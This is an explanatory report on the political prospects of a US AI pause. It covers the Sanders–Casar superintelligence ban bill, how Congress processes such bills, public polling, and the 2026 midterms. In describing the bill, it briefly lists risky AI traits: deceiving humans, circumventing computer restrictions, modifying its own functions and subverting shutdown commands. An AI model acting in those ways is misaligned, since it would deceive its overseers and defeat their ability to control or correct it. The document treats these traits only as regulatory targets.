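# The political feasibility of an AI pause: public opinion, party factions and legislative votes

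## What counts as an AI pause, and how a bill becomes law

An AI pause is a legal halt to developing artificial intelligence above some threshold, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Supporters want time to create safety rules and reach agreements with other countries, because they believe AI companies are losing control of what they build. Opponents argue that a country that pauses alone gives up its lead, and those in the United States usually worry about losing it to China. For some years, supporters proposed a pause mainly in open letters. In September 2026 the idea reached the US Congress as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would pause the most advanced AI work and permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities.

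Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bills often identify these systems by the amount of computation used to train them, because a number is easier to write into law than a definition of an ability. Superintelligence is still theoretical. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it a step beyond "artificial general intelligence", which is AI that could equal human reasoning. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI model designs a more capable successor and people stop being involved. Advocates of a pause worry about this process in particular because it could shorten the time between a warning sign and a system nobody can control.

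Companies can also stop voluntarily, and several have promised to do so under certain conditions. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill, his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or delay work if their models outpaced their safeguards. But companies can withdraw such promises. A legal pause binds every developer the law covers, including those that would rather continue, and it carries penalties.

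In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In 2025, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders quoted both appeals in March 2026 in support of a bill on data centers. On September 3, he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

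### Measures in order of strictness

Much of what governments have done about frontier AI is not binding. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov reported. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer and Republican Representative Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. These guidelines would also be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

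The mildest binding measure is a transparency requirement. Developers must disclose how they test their models, what dangers they found, or what accidents occurred, but the requirement does not otherwise restrict them.

Audits and mandatory tests go further because someone outside the company examines the model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would require developers to take part, bar those that don't from deploying covered systems, and set a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Developers that cooperate could still train larger models.

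An emergency suspension power lets an official stop a particular system or developer after finding a grave risk. Development stays legal by default, and the government must justify each suspension.

A conditional pause bans AI development above a threshold until some event occurs, whether or not anyone has shown that a given system is dangerous. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended after six months, but a conditional pause lasts until its condition is met, so its length depends heavily on who controls that condition.

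The most restrictive option is a permanent ban, which in American law lasts until Congress repeals it. The 2025 appeal falls slightly short of this, because its signatories wanted a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely, as well as strong public support (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026).

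This ordering ranks measures by their legal form, but their scope can matter as much. A permanent ban on something no company can yet build may cost the industry less next year than a six-month pause in current training runs. A legislator may therefore accept the ban but still reject the pause.

Data-center moratoriums don't fit on the scale because they regulate construction rather than AI models. Sanders introduced the main federal example, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), on March 25, 2026. Its official text (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. According to the summary in Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the halt would also cover upgrades to large AI data centers, and would end once Congress had passed laws on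 federal safety review, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval. Developers could meanwhile keep training models in existing data centers. They might also build abroad, though the bill would partly limit this by restricting exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The moratorium would therefore slow frontier AI only indirectly, by limiting the growth of computing power.

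The word "moratorium" has a second use that regularly causes confusion. The "moratorium on state AI laws" that members of Congress proposed in 2025 would have removed restraints on developers by stopping states from regulating AI. A vote for that moratorium is therefore close to the opposite of a vote for a pause. The proposal is an example of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. One such bill, H.R. 5388 of September 2025, would establish "a temporary moratorium preempting certain State laws that restrict artificial intelligence models", according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*.

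### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The sponsors had announced the bill and published a summary on September 3, which some reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, mistakenly give as the date of introduction. The bill combines a temporary pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, rightly treats these as separate requests, since a member of Congress could want any one without the others.

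The pause applies to "advanced" AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An operation is a single arithmetic step. The threshold in Hawley's testing bill is ten times higher, at 10^26, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so the stricter House bill would also cover more models. Training computation is only a rough proxy for ability, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

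During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. The deployment ban would not apply to a chatbot already on the market, but its maker could not improve it. Read literally, the ban on modification would also cover changes meant to make a model safer.

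The pause would begin immediately. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That condition sets no date, so the executive branch would largely control how long the pause lasts. A president who dislikes regulation could rush through minimal rules, while one who favors the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress could also prolong it by withholding money. The pause's length is therefore hard to predict from the bill's text, which makes its cost hard to estimate.

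Once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports, and a board of experts would advise the department on the science. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Legislators who found the rest of the bill too strong could in principle pass only this last provision, which amounts to an emergency suspension power.

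The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or is powerful enough to wipe out humanity or strip it of control, for instance by toppling the US government. This definition comes from the sponsors' September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it more broadly. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, AI at human level would have counted as superintelligence.

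The ban also covers systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Much of the dispute over the text concerns this clause. The bill lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify one's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including deploying it only within a company.

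In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argues that this clause outlaws systems already in use. He cites the sponsors' release, which asserted that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. He says METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. But Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems.

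Both readings can be correct. An ordinary chatbot may show none of the six traits. Schlangen has a good case about the leading models, because Casar promised in the release to "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI. A court could read "automate" more narrowly than the press release uses it, but the bill provides little guidance. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but Schlangen found the term only once in the bill, without a definition. A member who supports a ban on future superintelligence would therefore also have to decide whether to vote for what may be an immediate ban on current products.

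Company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violate certain provisions of the bill, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant meant to break the law. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also speak of a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

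### Where a bill can die

A member of either chamber can introduce a bill without anyone's permission, so introduction alone is weak evidence of a bill's chances. The chamber then refers the bill to one or more committees. S. 5493 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills end at this stage because the chair never takes them up. For example, the last action on Congress Docket's record for H.R. 5388, the preemption bill, is a referral to a dozen committees in December 2025.

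A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority leadership controls the schedule. A majority of members can force a vote over its objection only by signing a discharge petition, and few will sign one against their own leaders. In the Senate, the majority leader decides what to call up, but any senator can prolong debate, and ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a procedure called reconciliation. That procedure is meant for provisions that change federal spending or revenue, so a criminal ban on a technology would be hard to include.

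Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or let it become law unsigned. If he vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. A veto is a real possibility for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its charters and approvals are a form of mandatory licensing. The Standard reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

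Sponsors can bypass some of these stages by attaching their text to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. This works far better for a short provision than for a bill that creates a cabinet department, which is one reason a narrow measure can have better prospects than a broad one with the same supporters.

A bill also expires if it has not become law by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, and the present Congress ends in January 2027. Both versions of the Act were still in committee in November, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and the committees that consider them may have new chairs.

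Until a bill gets a vote, observers tend to count its cosponsors, the members who add their names to it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, for example, was among the House bill's original backers. An opponent can use a cosponsorship in the next campaign, so the list shows which members consider the bill safe to support publicly, and which parties and regions they come from. It is weaker evidence of how they will vote, because members risk little by signing a bill that everyone expects to stay in committee, can withdraw later, and don't have to support the version that reaches the floor. A missing name is weaker evidence still, because many members vote for bills they never cosponsored. The most informative names are those from the other party, the committee that holds the bill, and its leadership, since these members can advance the bill or risk political harm by backing it.

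## What the public says in polls

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want binding safety rules. Support for stopping development depends heavily on how the question is asked. About two-thirds favor a conditional pause when the only choices are support, oppose or unsure, but fewer than a third choose it when a slowdown is also an option.

### The pace of AI

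AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, just after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The poll found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 points. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which guards against the bias of volunteer samples.

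Other pollsters got similar results throughout the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% gave this answer in February. YouGov (2026), which draws on a panel of volunteers, also found 63% in a July poll for The Economist, including 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. YouGov's May figure was 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew and YouGov recruit respondents differently but got similar results, so the majority is unlikely to be an artifact of either method. The polls also show no clear growth in that majority between February and September.

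Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did. Another 19% called the pace of AI development about right, and 2% called it too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone chose a substantive answer, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a firm view tend to say "about right" when they can't easily say they don't know, and that the "too fast" majority doesn't depend on them.

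People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular policy. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes the result as a wish to slow AI but not stop it. Very few respondents wanted to stop it completely. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more respondents worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet most also thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China.

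Those last two wishes are hard to satisfy together, because the United States could slow down and still move faster than China only if China were also slow or agreed to slow down. Both sides of the pause debate can therefore quote the CBS poll accurately.

### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, offered adults four options for what American AI companies should do. In the poll, 30% said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% said they should slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

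Thirty percent chose Quinnipiac's option, far more than the "very few" in the CBS poll who wanted to stop AI completely, even though Quinnipiac published its results only two weeks after CBS finished interviewing. Quinnipiac's option is much milder because it covers only powerful systems and ends once someone can evaluate them. Stopping AI completely could also mean giving up chatbots and medical research.

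Support for a pause more than doubles when respondents are not offered a slowdown as an option. The survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025, whether they supported "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 67% were in favor, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea and mentioned none who opposed it, so the poll probably overstated support somewhat.

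Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found almost the same level of support for the Sanders–Casar proposal itself. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. The question combined the two policies, so the result doesn't show how many people supported only one of them.

The difference between 30% and 67% probably comes mostly from the alternatives respondents were offered. Many people who would rather slow AI down will accept a pause if the only other choice is to oppose one. In Congress, opponents of a strict bill can usually propose a milder one instead of defending inaction, and the polls suggest that most voters would prefer the milder bill.

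In a poll on January 19–21, 2025, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI oversight, asked 1,228 people to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI systems and having no regulation at all. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% chose the ban, 18% chose no regulation, and the remaining third chose neither. Support for the ban was nearly the same among Democrats (47%) and Republicans (48%).

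*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a different alternative to a ban. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The fall in support for a ban, from 48% in 2025 to 21%, is too large to be explained by the different samples and dates alone. Much of the support in 2025 was a rejection of having no rules.

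One result from the January 2025 poll may matter more for legislation. Overall, 73% of respondents, and 74% in each party, chose a system in which companies must meet safety requirements and a government board must approve advanced models before release. Prior approval is one of the most intrusive parts of the Sanders–Casar bill, and voters seem to prefer it to the ban.

Pollsters asking about superintelligence often combine people who want a delay with those who want a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* gives a headline figure of 64%, which combines people who said superhuman AI should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable with those who said nobody should ever develop it.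 For "expert-level" AI, the institute reported the two answers separately, and 40% wanted to halt it until someone proved it safe, while 17% never wanted it. If opinion on superhuman AI divides in a similar way, most of the 64% want something close to a conditional pause. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either technology as quickly as possible.

Pollsters also try to make questions harder by mentioning a drawback. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, polled registered voters in September 2025. Its *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. The drop may have as much to do with the words "government oversight" as with the delay. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even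 if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. People who already think AI is moving too fast are unlikely to see delay as a drawback.

Mentioning China doesn't by itself turn voters against caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in 10 registered voters chose careful development that manages risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). But the careful option still meant developing AI, and many respondents may have assumed that a careful United States would stay ahead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should take priority over leading the innovation race, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, Sada El-Balad reports. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

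Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly corrects for this. It measures support for slowing AI by averaging agreement with three statements, after reversing the score for the one that opposes regulation that slows AI down. Someone who agrees with everything therefore gets a lower score than a consistent supporter. The study's measure of support for bans has no such check, because all three of its statements favor a ban.

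An Ipsos poll from March 2026 may contain some of this bias. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites its finding that 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the same poll, 76% agreed that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI. The two views are compatible, but campaigns could give very different impressions of public opinion by quoting only one figure or the other.

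### Who pays for the polls

Much of the polling on pauses and bans comes from organizations that want stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that its purpose is to promote public oversight against catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and that it has a sister advocacy organization. The Future of Life Institute, Demand Progress and Public Citizen also campaign for regulation. AP-NORC, Pew, Quinnipiac, Gallup and the news organizations do not campaign for it, but they ask about specific policies less often.

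A sponsored poll can still be accurate. The AI Policy Institute found 78% support for mandatory standards over no regulation, which is lower than the 86% Quinnipiac found for independent standards. Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose and the results they put first.

Both sides of the debate over preempting state AI laws have paid for polls. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters for a technology industry group, 75% wanted a single national AI policy. Earlier that year, the advocacy group Common Sense Media asked about a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Even Republicans opposed it, by 50% to 31% (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). Voters can want a single national policy and still object to losing state protections before one exists.

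Older polls are useful mainly as history. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov found 58–61% support at about the same time, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its own more neutral wording may explain the difference. Support looks higher in 2025 and 2026, at 67% and 68%, but the wording and the kind of pause also changed. The AI Policy Institute asked about slowing AI down. In its 2023 polling, 72% of voters wanted this and 8% wanted to speed up, according to Vox. A year later the institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that, judging by its polling, "stopping AI development is not seen as an option".

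Quinnipiac has repeated one question in the same words, so its results are easier to compare over time. The share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

### Whether the parties are moving apart

In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and 58% of respondents agreed, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). Party made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, so they conclude that the parties "are of one mind".

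That conclusion is a little too strong. Democrats are mostly more liberal than Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The adjusted result means that party adds little to a prediction that already includes ideology. A member of Congress faces the unadjusted gap of 12 points.

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, also a gap of 12 points. On nearly the same question in AP-NORC's September poll, the shares were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. If each party makes up about a third of each sample, sampling error alone could produce a change of roughly 10 points, so the widening is plausible but unproven. Most of the apparent change is among Democrats.

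Other evidence from 2026 points to a small gap between the parties. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded from Ipsos data in February that Republicans and Democrats held largely the same views on AI's progress and promise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking in comments the center published. CBS found in September that opinions did not closely follow party. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation, and 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. The published results don't name a sponsor.

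The partisan gap seems to depend more on the question than on when it was asked. It is narrow for general principles such as safety, and wider when the question names an institution or a physical project. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers on safety mandates, but 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, in law.

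Data centers divide the parties more than any other subject in these polls. When Quinnipiac asked voters in September 2026 about building an AI data center in their community, 85% of Democrats and 76% of independents were opposed, as was a smaller majority of Republicans (55%, with 39% in favor), according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy linked the opposition to concerns about the environment, noise and energy use. AP-NORC found that Democrats gave more weight to preventing environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China. Sponsors who want Republican votes for a pause therefore have reason to talk about human control, which both parties' voters consider important, and to avoid environmental arguments.

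The table below compares the main questions, from general views on pace and priorities to outright bans.

| Question | Source and date | Who is behind the poll | All | Dem. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, Sept. 2026 | News agency and research center | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI is developing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | Polling firm, for The Economist | 63% | 68% | 56% |
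| Safety is the priority, rather than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | Not named | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, Apr. 2025 | University | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| Safety mandates and prior approval, rather than no regulation | Transformer, Jan. 2025 | Campaigns for regulation | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Slow down (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | University | 47% | – | – |
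| Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | University | 30% | – | – |
| Pause until stronger regulations exist (support or oppose) | Verasight, July–Aug. 2025 | Survey firm | 67% | – | – |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Common Dreams, Sept. 2026 | Progressive polling firm | 68% | – | – |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Campaigns for regulation | 64% | – | – |
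| Ban more powerful AI, rather than have no regulation | Transformer, Jan. 2025 | Campaigns for regulation | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Ban more powerful AI, rather than set mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Campaigns for regulation | 21% | – | – |

### Which party people trust

Neither party has a secure advantage on AI, although the size of the Democrats' lead can depend on how pollsters ask the question. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In April 2026, Fox News offered voters only the two parties, and they favored the Democrats 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026).

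Democrats had their widest lead on AI in Quinnipiac's September poll of registered voters, 42% to 29%. But in the same survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), voters wanted Democrats to win the House by 51% to 39%. The 13-point lead on AI is close to this 12-point measure of the party's general popularity, so Democrats don't appear to have earned any special trust on the subject.

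In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in 10 thought neither was. Republicans do not yet uniformly support President Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* reports that 77% of them approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure.

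The large undecided group could make Republican opinion unstable. Voters without a firm view on an issue often adopt the position of politicians they trust, which political scientists call following a party cue. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain. If he attacked a pause bill and it became a campaign issue, Republican support for pausing could fall quickly. Support could also rise if he changed his mind. Levendusky sees an opening for either party if it can convince voters it has the right approach.

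### Experiments on attitudes to regulation

In a survey experiment, researchers show different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, which lets them isolate the effect of a party cue or a counterargument. Comparing polls taken at different times can't do this, since many other things change between them.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of the largest experiments on AI regulation, with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. It uses a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposed policy and measure how each one changes support. The results are useful for designing a regulator because respondents, like legislators, must judge combinations of features. The experiment doesn't test how an opposition campaign would affect support.

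The same study asked all participants how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it agreed more strongly. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. This result combines seven countries, so it could hide a relationship that exists only in the United States.

The evidence for party cues is weaker. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed people in Germany and the United States about AI moderation, meaning restrictions on what AI systems produce. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely to favor all four kinds of moderation it covered. The study attributes this to signals from party leaders. But the survey did not randomly assign those signals, so people may instead have chosen their party because they already held such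 views. In the study's statistical model, women scored 0.51 higher than men on support for moderation for safety and 0.34 higher on support for moderation to reduce bias.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll came closer to a political debate by attaching a counterargument to each main choice about regulation. Mandatory standards still won every time, which is some evidence that support for them is robust. However, the poll didn't withhold the counterarguments from a random group, so it can't show how much they changed people's answers. A similar experiment could show a pause bill with Sanders's name on it to a random half of respondents and the same bill without a name to the rest. The difference would estimate how many Republicans the bill would lose because he sponsored it.

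### From a poll answer to support for a bill

A poll question describes a policy in a sentence or two, while a bill has penalties, exceptions and an agency to enforce it. Someone who told Data for Progress that they supported the pause and the ban could still object to 20-year prison terms, or to a clause that may outlaw some of today's leading models. Most respondents have probably never heard of those provisions, but opponents will talk about them.

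A bill's details can also make it more attractive than the proposal described in a poll question. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. This provision might reassure voters who fear that only China would benefit from an American pause, if they believed such agreements were achievable.

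Distrust of government is another obstacle. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 97% of Americans said AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the government should create rules for private AI companies, and 53% wanted companies to develop rules together. A Fox News poll in early 2026 found little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until a new federal department was ready, so opponents could use that distrust to argue against the bill. Supporters could reply that people trust the companies even less, citing Quinnipiac's poll, in which 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

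More people currently strongly favor a pause than strongly oppose it. In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favored a pause, 31% somewhat favored it, and only 16% opposed it at all. Even if everyone who somewhat favored a pause switched sides, opponents would have only a narrow majority of those with an opinion. This support is strong, but Verasight's respondents had not yet heard a campaign against a pause.

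A pause starts with more public support than most controversial bills need. But members of Congress also consider salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. They can safely ignore a 67% majority if few people in it would change their vote over AI.

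## Elections and campaign money

In a competitive district, a member of Congress is most vulnerable in the general election, where an opponent can use an unpopular vote to win over undecided voters. In a safe district, only the primary threatens an incumbent. Few people vote in primaries, so a small group that cares intensely about AI can matter more there than a large majority that doesn't. Campaign money can sway either kind of election, and it can also influence members whom no group has attacked but who fear they could be the next target.

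The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were the first in which campaigns across the country fought over AI and the data centers that run it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

### What the exit polls measured

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Much of the post-election coverage cited the combined 56%. But published accounts disagree about whether the question covered AI as well as data centers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the issue as AI and data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS have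 shared exit-poll data in past elections, so all three accounts are probably describing the same question.

If the question was about data centers, the 56% doesn't measure concern about AI in general. Even if it named both data centers and AI, a voter whose electricity bill had risen would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI, and only the second has an obvious reason to want a pause. Climate Power, an advocacy group, wants the new Congress to make technology companies pay for the power infrastructure they need, use clean energy and give communities a say over projects (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026). Congress could do all of that without restricting AI training.

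An August survey of 1,000 adults asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran it, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. That figure probably understates how much distrust of AI contributes to the opposition, because people tend to give the most concrete reason first. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather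 than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

The exit poll also let voters call as many issues "crucial" as they liked. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes the AP's poll as a survey of about 80,000 people in all 50 states. More than half of voters in that poll called government corruption crucial, according to Head Topics' *AP Voter Poll Links Trump Policies and Inflation to Republican Midterm Losses*, compared with the 23% who said the same of AI and data centers in the NBC poll.

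Few voters chose AI when pollsters made them pick one issue. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election, said AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the days before the election, in which 42% of registered voters said limiting data-center construction was very important or the most important issue. But 48% picked the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left about 13% for everything else.

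The 56% and the 1% are compatible because many voters counted AI or data centers against a candidate, but very few chose a candidate for that reason alone. Republican voters are the clearest example. Most told the CBS News exit poll that they opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. A Republican legislator who votes against a pause has little to fear from those voters in a general election, though a primary challenger could give them a Republican alternative.

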